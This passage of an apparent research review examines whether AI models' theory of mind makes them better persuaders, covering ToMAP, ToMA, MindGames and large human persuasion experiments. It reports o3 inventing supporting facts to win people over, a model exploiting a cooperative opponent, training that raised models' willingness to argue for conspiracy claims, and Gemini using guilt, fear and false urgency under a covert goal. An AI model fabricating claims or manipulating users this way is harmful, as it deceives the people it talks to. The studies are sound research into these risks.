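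Han and colleagues checked the listeners' self-reports by having people read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final attitude. These inferences matched the self-reports 78 percent of the time, which supports the scoring but doesn't show that the arguments would have convinced the people reading them. The gains persisted with two larger listeners, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-4o-mini. With these listeners, the Qwen persuader averaged 3.33 originally, 9.77 after reinforcement learning and 11.77 with the predictors.

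### When the partner's goal counts too

ToMAP's prompt calls the listener "your OPPONENT" and tells the persuader to keep arguing for its claim whatever the listener says. By contrast, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained an agent called ToMA on data from role-played scenes in which two characters have private goals. In one scene, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share.

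The training works as follows:

1. The model reads the opening of a conversation and writes two alternative descriptions of what is going on in the characters' minds, covering things like beliefs, desires and emotions.
2. It writes two possible next remarks for each description, making four candidates.
3. For each candidate, the software plays the conversation forward by up to four turns, with another language model as the partner.
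4. A judge model scores how far each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and the software averages the two scores.
5. Candidates that average at least 9 become training examples, or the best one if none gets that far. The model learns to write the description and then the remark that followed from it.

Hwang and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model and with the original model prompted to write down mental states before speaking. The relationship score runs from −5 to 5 and measures whether the conversation helped or hurt the characters' relationship.

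| Model | Goal: original | Goal: prompted | Goal: ToMA | Relationship: original | Relationship: prompted | Relationship: ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.25 | 5.93 | 6.84 | 0.97 | 1.54 | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.26 | 7.30 | 7.67 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.11 | 6.67 | 7.48 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 2.37 |

Some of the improvement came from learning good remarks alone. Qwen2.5-3B trained only on the remarks scored 6.60 for goals and 1.92 for relationships. Adding the descriptions raised those scores by another 0.24 and 0.26, and raised Llama's by 0.60 and 1.09.

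The same model played both characters and these scores average the two, so they don't measure influence over someone else. Hwang and colleagues also paired ToMA with untrained partners of four sizes on the harder scenes. The 7B version came closer to its character's goal than the prompted model did with three of the four partners, and the 3B version with only two. The two characters' average score rose in seven of the eight pairings.

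In terms of the insurance example, ToMA's selection rule gives both sides equal weight, while ToMAP sets $w$ to 1. The threshold of 9 is stricter than equal weighting alone. Scores are capped at 10, so an average of 9 requires both characters to score at least 8, which rules out one winning at the other's expense. The fallback is weaker because, if no candidate reaches 9, a conversation scoring 10 and 2 beats one scoring 5.5 for both. GTAlign's geometric mean would have picked the even one.

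Selecting for both parties doesn't guarantee that the agent treats both well afterwards. Hwang and colleagues write that ToMA improves its partner's outcome as well as its own, but their figures don't always support this. When the 7B agent met the largest partner, its own goal score rose from 3.77 to 4.14, but the joint average only rose from 5.83 to 5.86. If the joint average is the simple mean of the two scores, the partner's score fell from about 7.9 to 7.6. They also found that the 3B version failed in some conversations by ignoring its partner's preferences or putting itself first.

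"Goal" here means whatever the script gave the character, so a high score for the partner doesn't mean the partner is better off. The judge was also a language model, although three other judge models gave a similar ranking and human checkers found its reasoning valid 93 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues warn that others could exploit the same abilities for manipulation, in scams or political persuasion.

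### Does a better guess make for better persuasion?

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, try to improve a model's guess about what the listener is thinking. Their method works out whether the listener is unwilling, hesitant or willing, then what belief underlies that attitude, and then which of nine strategies to use, such as a logical appeal or reflecting the listener's feelings. At each step it retrieves similar moments from 404 annotated conversations. The model gets no further training.

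With this help, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 50 to 73 percent accuracy on desires, from 39 to 55 on beliefs and from 21 to 40 on strategies. GPT-5, without the retrieved examples, scored 72 percent on desires, 22 on beliefs and 23 on strategies. The lead on beliefs is probably inflated, because a GPT-5 judge marks the answers against annotations that follow a set phrasing, which the retrieved examples reveal. In the paper's example, a man preparing for an interview doubts that online privacy matters to a rural development project. GPT-5 answered that he thinks studying privacy is unnecessary and prefers to focus on infrastructure. Ma and colleagues count this as wrong because the annotation says he is "uncertain". A strategy answer counts as correct if it matches the strategy the persuader in the dataset used next, whether or not that strategy worked.

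Ma and colleagues also had six volunteers talk to the systems. Raters found the team's own system more persuasive than GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning in 43 percent of comparisons and less persuasive in 36 percent. The researchers did not measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

A cleaner comparison comes from El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. In one version, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the messages. Against the original model, where 50 percent would be a tie, the two versions won as follows:

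| Task | Learned from preferred messages | Also predicted the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| Elections | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Social media | 54.1% | 55.0% |

Learning to predict thoughts helped a little on two tasks and not at all on sales, the category that includes the book club's problem. It didn't consistently make the messages more dishonest than the simpler training did. In Qwen's social media posts, the rate of disinformation rose from 1.7 percent to 4.0 percent with the simpler training and to 4.8 percent with thought prediction. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent with the simpler training and to 5.5 percent with thought prediction.

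Information about the listener's mind made a larger difference when it went into the reward. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small persuader against a simulated listener with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a belief tied to its identity or a dislike of pressure. After each turn, the software asked a copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether the persuader had understood what worried it and whether it felt more open than before. The persuader earned a reward as the probability of "yes" rose, in addition to a reward for the final decision. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version without the questions and 25.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

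This persuader is not given a list of the listener's beliefs, but it learned to find them out. About 80 percent of its opening turns contained an open question about the listener's concerns, though nobody had told it to ask. A good adviser would also ask such questions. After asking "What puts you off the calls?", the speaker could mention the Thursday group or give a speech about quiet evenings.

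A company can't directly read the probability that a human customer will say "yes", and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the results would apply to people. Simply giving more weight to the listener's feelings didn't help either. With double the weight, acceptance was only 30 percent, because the persuader left the listener feeling receptive without getting a decision. None of the three questions is about whether the listener feels pressured, and Liu and colleagues suggest that adding such a question could penalize manipulation directly.

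### From helpful modeling to persuasion

All these systems learned to model minds while pursuing goals in a conversation. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a helpful model trained as in GTAlign or *BASIS* becomes a better persuader. Such an experiment would test the link between the first two premises of the case for alarm, for which the evidence so far is indirect.

The nearest test comes from Microsoft Research. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to bargain on a person's behalf in games such as haggling over a price or dividing supplies. In one experiment, the model learned to write down what the other side wanted, act, and then predict the response. It did better in every negotiation game they tested than a version that had learned from the actions alone, and its skill carried over better to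 other games. Writing down a model of the other party's mind thus improved influence in new settings, but both the training and the tests were about bargaining.

Skill at forecasting the other side's next action in writing predicted how well a negotiation went, but skill at inferring its preferences in writing did not. Neither *BASIS* nor GTAlign directly rewards that kind of forecast. A developer who added a field for "what the user will do if I say this" would move closer to planning theory of mind and to whatever makes a negotiator effective.

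Training for helpfulness may at first make a model worse at bargaining. Hua and colleagues found that friendly general-purpose models revealed their own side's private information and conceded too easily. In their marketplace game, the small model scored 0.17 out of 1 before training and 0.84 afterwards, just above GPT-4.1. This weakness therefore offers little protection against someone willing to train the model to overcome it.

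A model's willingness to persuade, like its skill, can carry over to topics it wasn't trained on. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics. The model then argued for conspiracy claims 59 percent of the time, up from 23 percent, without being told to persuade anyone. They measured how often the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded. Because they trained it on persuasive writing, the result doesn't show whether a model that has only learned to describe users would behave the same way.

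For a proper test, researchers could train one copy of a model with all the *BASIS* rewards and another with only the reward for the solution. They would then tell both to argue for something that serves a third party, and measure the effect on people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) showed that persuasion training can raise a small model's effect on real readers, but it didn't vary user modeling.

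The test should also include a round in which both copies get the same short persuasion training, because ToMAP's persuader could make little use of information about its listener until it had been rewarded for persuading. A helpful assistant might pass the test before that round and fail it afterwards. The extra round would take little compute. Han and colleagues trained for 200 steps of about 400 seconds each, or roughly 22 hours on five graphics cards.

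## Tests of theory of mind, and persuasion that does without it

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested children's theory of mind with a short story, in what they call a false-belief test. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Very young children tend to say the box, because that is where the marble is. Older children say the basket, because Sally still believes it is there.

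*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, opened the debate about theory of mind in language models in 2023. He reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed the classic tests without being trained to. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), GPT-3.5 performed like a nine-year-old, but under stricter controls even the stronger GPT-4 performed only like a child of six or seven. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) calls this result widely contested.

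Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied that small changes to the stories made the models' performance collapse. If the box is made of glass, for instance, Sally can see the marble as she walks in, so "the basket" is the wrong answer. A model that has read many versions of the Sally story might still give that answer.

Even a perfect score wouldn't have settled the dispute. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that anyone can predict where Sally will look by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The rule doesn't involve beliefs, and it would be little help to someone trying to change what Sally does.

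### What the tests of 2026 find

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen models on 11,117 questions from nine theory-of-mind tests. A version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023 got 71.6 percent right on average, and GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026, got 70.9 percent. The models had to reply with only the label of an answer, so the newer one may have had little chance to use its reasoning. Even so, tests on which these two models score about the same are a poor guide to how much models have improved.

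GPT-5.6-Luna did worst on SimpleToM, which asks about a character's behavior as well as the mental state behind it. The model answered 49.7 percent of the two-choice questions correctly, which is about chance. Models can also predict what another player will do and fail to act on the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a game in which two players want different outings but would rather go together than apart. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but it didn't do so when it played.

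Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, therefore test whether models can use what they infer. Their game relies on Schelling points, the choices people converge on when they have to coordinate without talking. Two copies of a model each play a character, and both have to pick the same word from a list. Suppose one is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what:

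- If each knows the other's job, they should pick "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, they should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

When one player knew more than the other, most of the 14 models found the right word only 20 to 30 percent of the time. The better-informed player usually failed to account for what the other didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right word nearly every time in that condition and when both players knew everything. When neither player knew the other's job, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

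That instruction helped weaker models less. They wrote about the other player's knowledge but often got it wrong, so a prompt can make a model describe someone's mind without making the description accurate. Gemini's lead also calls for caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the ten scenarios, and its own associations between words and jobs may have matched the intended answers. It also graded the reasoning traces. Rocca and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and have not yet tested the game on people.

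Games make it harder for a model to rely on memory, but they also bring measurement problems. Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited 1,855 games they had run with seven models and found serious errors in their own first release. A limit of 1,024 tokens had cut some models off before they answered, and the software had silently filled in a fixed move. In a word-matching game, 35.7 percent of the recorded moves were filled in this way.

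In another game, which involves bluffing, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides whether to challenge the other's claim. The first release compared the models with an ideal bluffing rate of 34 percent, which belonged to a game with different payoffs. In the game the models played, the ideal strategy is to bluff two-thirds of the time on numbers of 3 or below. In the corrected data, rewording the game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to at least 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. A model's bluffing rate in one version of the game is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons about other minds or how readily it deceives them.

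### What real users had in mind

None of these tests involves a real user. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with AI models about tasks of their own choosing and, as they chatted, privately note why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. In one conversation, a request for help with preparing for a trip looked routine, but the note showed that the user was an inexperienced traveler anxious about going abroad.

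GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to guess the notes from the conversations. A judge model scored each guess from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The three models averaged 2.93 for the reasons behind messages. For reactions to replies they averaged only 2.54, although they could usually see what the user wrote next. Users also left much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages, which contained only 450 cases of it, compared with about 1,000 in the notes from the same conversations.

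These scores suggest that an assistant's written account of why someone is asking will often be incomplete or wrong. In the book-club case, the woman said that she had joined only two calls, and the assistant guessed that she was embarrassed about it. The scores don't show that the models understand people badly, since several reasons may fit the same message equally well. The notes are also an imperfect standard, because they include only thoughts the participants were aware of, and writing them down may have changed what people thought.

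The same three models predicted the user's next message better, though still poorly, when Jin and colleagues gave them the accurate notes. The average similarity between their predictions and the real message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 21.3 to 35.5.

### MindGames: winning by leaving things out

Predicting a person's next message still differs from changing it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests planning theory of mind directly with a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three AI policies. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes. In the AI example, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't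 care about each attribute.

The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the nine. In the example from the 2026 paper, the persuader wants proposal A, the target likes all three attributes, and the target starts out preferring C. It doesn't know four facts:

- A will speed up development.
- C will reduce safety and control.
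- B will speed up development.
- B will increase public trust.

The target gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and takes one away for each effect it dislikes. Suppose that A and B start at 0 and C at 1. (These starting scores are illustrative, but the rules of the game require the same gaps between them.)

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it started with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
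| Those, and that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because the target keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
| Those, and that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by disclosing the first two facts and keeping quiet about B. Each statement is true and relevant, but the target would choose differently if it knew everything. All games follow this pattern, so a persuader can't win without leaving the target partly uninformed. Here the target still gains from the conversation, because A is better for it than C, but an honest adviser would have led it to B. The woman in the book club would be in a similar position if the assistant told her about the Thursday group and left out how to cancel.

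Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. A persuader who discloses $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$P_{win} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of mentioning neither harmful fact, and the bracket is the chance of then mentioning both helpful ones. The probability peaks at 7.5 percent when $n$ is 6.

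Each game has one of two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader reads a summary of what the target knows and values, which is in effect a finished user model. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to get this information by asking. To win reliably, it must realize that it needs the information, ask the right questions, and work out which facts would change the target's choice.

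### Three kinds of target

The 2026 paper compares human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on three kinds of target.

1. The first target is a bot that responds only to facts. It answers questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but never volunteers anything, and flattery and rhetoric have no effect on it.
2. The second is a person playing a role. Moore and colleagues assigned each participant a set of values and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted them.
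3. The third is a person with their own values, which a survey recorded beforehand. The persuader can now also try to change what the target cares about.

These are the percentages of games in which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal:

| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| Person playing a role | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
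| Person with their own values | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

o3 did no better than random disclosure against the bot in the hidden condition. It asked fewer questions about the bot's mind than the human persuaders did, 4.7 per game compared with 6.1, and disclosed about twice as many facts. Human results ranged from winning every game to winning none.

With human targets, o3 was at least as persuasive as people were. Its lead was statistically significant in the revealed conditions but could be due to chance in the hidden ones. The 94 percent should be read with caution because it represents 17 wins in only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't fit their assigned or surveyed values, which removed 65 of the 83 games in that condition. With those games included, o3 still beat the human persuaders when it could read the target's survey answers, but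 seeing the answers no longer made a significant difference to its success.

### How o3 persuaded people without asking

Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have done if it had received the same facts as the people playing roles. In the hidden condition, o3's messages persuaded the people in 51 percent of games but would have persuaded the bot in only 2 percent. The human persuaders' messages would also have persuaded the bot in 2 percent. Most of the successful persuasion of people therefore did not depend on finding the two decisive facts.

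People were easier to persuade than the bot. They often said unprompted what they cared about, and o3 asked fewer than one question per game about their minds. They could also accept the persuader's proposal when it tied with their own favorite, whereas the bot always stuck with its earlier choice. But judged by the assigned values and all the facts, people in the role-play games never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19 percent of those games they chose better.

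Statistical checks by Moore and colleagues don't support another possible explanation, that o3 overwhelmed people with text. Its messages to the role-players were almost three times as long as the human persuaders', but longer messages were associated with less success in the role-play games. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3's many disclosures helped, though the number of different facts disclosed made no clear difference.

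In the published conversations, o3 also made claims that nothing in the game's materials supports. The persuader knows only whether each proposal raises or lowers each attribute. Yet when someone worried about protein in a school's new menu, o3 replied that dietitians had helped to draft the plan. In an ocean-energy game, a target wrote that the health of the oceans mattered most to them, and o3 answered that reefs around the turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 percent. The target ended up choosing o3's proposal. By Google DeepMind's definition, misrepresenting information in this way is manipulation. In the ocean game, o3 also fitted its claim to what the target had just said.

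### What the written description added

One reading of these results, taken from the 2026 paper's title, is that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. Rhetoric and confidently stated made-up claims persuaded people without it, which fits with large trials in which models changed people's views on politics and conspiracy theories. This reading weakens the second premise of the case for alarm, that better modeling of minds makes a system more persuasive. It also means an assistant with no written user model isn't necessarily a weak persuader.

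The other reading supports the premise. When success depended on knowing the target's mind, a written description of it raised o3's success from 6 to 65 percent. In *ToMAP*, by contrast, knowing the listener's attitudes helped models little until they had been trained with rewards for persuading. Moore and colleagues gave o3 no such training. The type of model may explain much of the difference. In the 2025 experiments, two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, won 78 and about 70 percent of their revealed games against the bot, while GPT-4o and two Llama models, which aren't reasoning models, won 20 percent or less. ToMAP's persuaders weren't reasoning models either. A model that reasons at length may be able to exploit a good description of someone without any training in persuasion.

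The experimenters supplied the description in MindGames, and it was accurate. An assistant that writes its own description could be wrong about the user, as the models in *ThoughtTrace* often were. With the bot, o3's difficulty was obtaining the information. Moore and colleagues think this suggests that o3 associates cues with successful moves, whereas humans understand mental states as causes of behavior.

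The 2025 paper gives a reason to doubt that the gap is so deep. In one variant of the hidden condition, o1-preview had to choose explicitly, on each turn, between asking about the target's mind and disclosing a fact. It won 80 percent of these games, up from about 20 percent in the normal version. The test had only 20 games, and merely hinting that the model might ask questions didn't help. But the result suggests that o1-preview could both get the information and use it once the format made asking an obvious option. GTAlign similarly makes a model consider a clarifying question before each reply, in order to help the user.

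*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) offers some evidence that models also act on descriptions they write themselves. Das and Dube had a small reasoning model play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against simple opponents, and after each sentence of its trace they checked how it classified the opponent and which move it favored. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model typically settled on the opponent's type 40 percent of the way through the trace and on its own move only near the end. In one round they examined closely, the model recognized that the opponent would cooperate whatever it did, and chose to defect within about five sentences. Defecting maximizes a player's own score, so the model had used an accurate description of a cooperative opponent to take advantage of it.

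Moore and colleagues say o3's failure in the hidden condition could reflect limits in planning or in keeping track of information, or a poor fit with a bot that gives such limited replies. GPT-4o classified the persuaders' messages for the bot, and in a check of 74 messages it missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something. Moore and colleagues also suspect that people may still be more persuasive than models like o3 when the target thinks hard about each argument, but they haven't tested this.

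### Models newer than o3

Nobody appears to have published MindGames results for a model newer than o3. The nearest test is in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), where models had to change what characters believe by controlling what those characters see. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It can move people and objects between rooms, but it can't argue with anyone.

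Slater and colleagues also turned each task into an ordinary quiz, with a story that produces the same beliefs followed by questions about them. On the 440 tasks that included a false belief, four of the six models scored as follows (the other two, older and smaller, almost never succeeded in planning):

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
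| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

The quiz scores are close together, and the best planner scored lowest. GPT-5, released a few months after o3, was also the only model to beat the human participants, who had to pass two practice tasks first. Like the people, the models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, which Slater and colleagues consider good news for safety. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

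These results make it risky to assume that current models still lack planning theory of mind. However, the test mostly covers the part of the problem that o3 could already handle. The characters go wherever the model sends them and have no hidden values to discover, so GPT-5 never had to ask them what they wanted, which is where o3 failed.

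## Experiments with people: personal information, persuasion and manipulation

By 2026, AI models were better than expert human persuaders at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations, some with AI models and some with humans. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

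In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI model. They prompted the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. For each kind of human persuader, the table shows how much further people moved than the control group, and how many points further than that people moved after talking to an AI model.

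| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
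| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their small improvement may have been due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average, even though the best in each expert group could win £1,000.

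The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading matters a great deal for an election months away, but it may matter less to a company trying to stop a customer from cancelling, which may need the effect to last only until the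 end of the chat.

Earlier results were much less one-sided. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared how persuasive models and humans were. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those seven used versions of GPT-3. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and the choice of model, the format and the subject together accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies. With only 12 results, however, some of that fit may be luck, and none of the three factors was significant alone.

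### More claims in place of better-chosen ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's lead to how much it wrote. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

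The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People also seemed unable to notice inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from roughly three claims to fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as they were, so the debaters must have persuaded more per claim. They may have chosen claims to suit the person, but the humans' own reports don't support this. In 71 percent of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions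 than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. A long list may look like a strong case, or it may be more likely to include the one argument the person is receptive to. If the second explanation is right, making many claims can work in place of a user model. An assistant that knew nothing about the woman in the book club could mention the newcomers' group, the next three books, the cost per call and the option to pause, and one of these might be what she cared about.

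### What a profile of the listener adds

Two well-known studies found that personal information makes AI more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either a human or GPT-4 on topics such as whether social media is making people stupid. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the person's agreement with its side. Without them, its lead over humans could have been due to chance.

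In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested short written appeals about products, health and politics. Appeals that AI had tailored to the reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared several ways of making a model more persuasive and found that personal information added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Filling the conversation with factual claims made far more difference, which is why the 2026 experiments prompted models to do it. The 2025 study covered more than 76,000 people, 19 models and more than 700 political issues, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work.

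The designs differ in ways that could produce this disagreement:

- **The comparison.** The 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 with a human debater, so it combines the effect of the personal facts with the effect of being GPT-4. The *Levers* study compared models that had personal information with models that didn't.
- **The sample.** Hölbling and colleagues list 300 participants for each of Salvi's comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. A study of that size can easily overestimate an effect.
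- **The room available.** The appeals in the Matz study ran to between 100 and 200 words, so it mattered a lot which argument went in. At 294 words a reply, a six-exchange conversation gives a model about 1,800 words, enough to include most of the arguments it might otherwise have to choose between.

The last difference suggests that a user model should help a persuader more when the message must be short, as in a phone notification or a line beside the "cancel" button. None of these studies tested that directly.

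These experiments also tested something narrower than explicit user modeling. The personal information they used was a profile, a set of facts collected before the conversation started. A profile of the book-club member might give her age, income and introversion score. It wouldn't include her belief that everyone on the calls already knows each other, the belief an assistant would have to change to keep her. In the helping trace, the assistant inferred this belief from her message.

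A description that contains the beliefs and values a choice depends on can make a very large difference, as it did for o3 against the MindGames bot. The small effect of profiles in political conversations therefore shows that age, politics and similar facts add little when a model can cover most of the arguments anyway, not that reasoning about a person is of little use.

A fixed profile also doesn't track how a person changes. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from GPT-5 instead of only at the beginning and end. Of the 84 people whose beliefs they traced this way, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 moved substantially in the early exchanges and then drifted part of the way back. A persuader that kept an updated estimate of the person's belief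 could stop before the person drifted back, or change tactics with someone who wasn't moving. The researchers were measuring the listeners, so we don't know whether GPT-5 did anything like this.

### Manipulative cues and manipulative success

Someone who changes their mind in these experiments may have done so for good reasons. Google DeepMind's nine studies, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, looked specifically at manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, personal finance or health. Under explicit steering, the prompt instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, the prompt gave it the same kind of goal without asking for manipulative cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

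Participants rated their belief or preference from 0 to 100 before and after. If someone already leaned the model's way or was neutral, the researchers recorded whether the belief became stronger. If someone leaned the other way, they recorded whether it flipped to the model's side of 50. They then offered everyone two chances to act:

| Subject | What the model argued for | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
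|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Supporting or opposing a policy | Sign a petition | Give up part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group |
| Finance | A safer or a riskier fund | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus (£1 in the UK) on the chosen investments |
| Health | One of two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of the bonus for a trial supply |

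The funds, supplements and campaign groups were inventions, as participants learned afterwards.

A judge model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. So a covert goal led to some manipulation even when the model was told not to deceive.

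Using these cues more than three times as often made no detectable difference in the policy studies, where both kinds of steering changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the information cards did. In finance, explicit steering strengthened more beliefs than non-explicit steering, but the two were about equally good at flipping beliefs and getting people to stake money. Explicit steering had a clearer advantage in health, where it flipped more beliefs than either non-explicit steering or the cards. People who talked to the non-explicitly steered model about health were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards.

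Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the causes could run in either direction. A model might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these results for the number of cues and outcomes they tested, so some may be due to chance.

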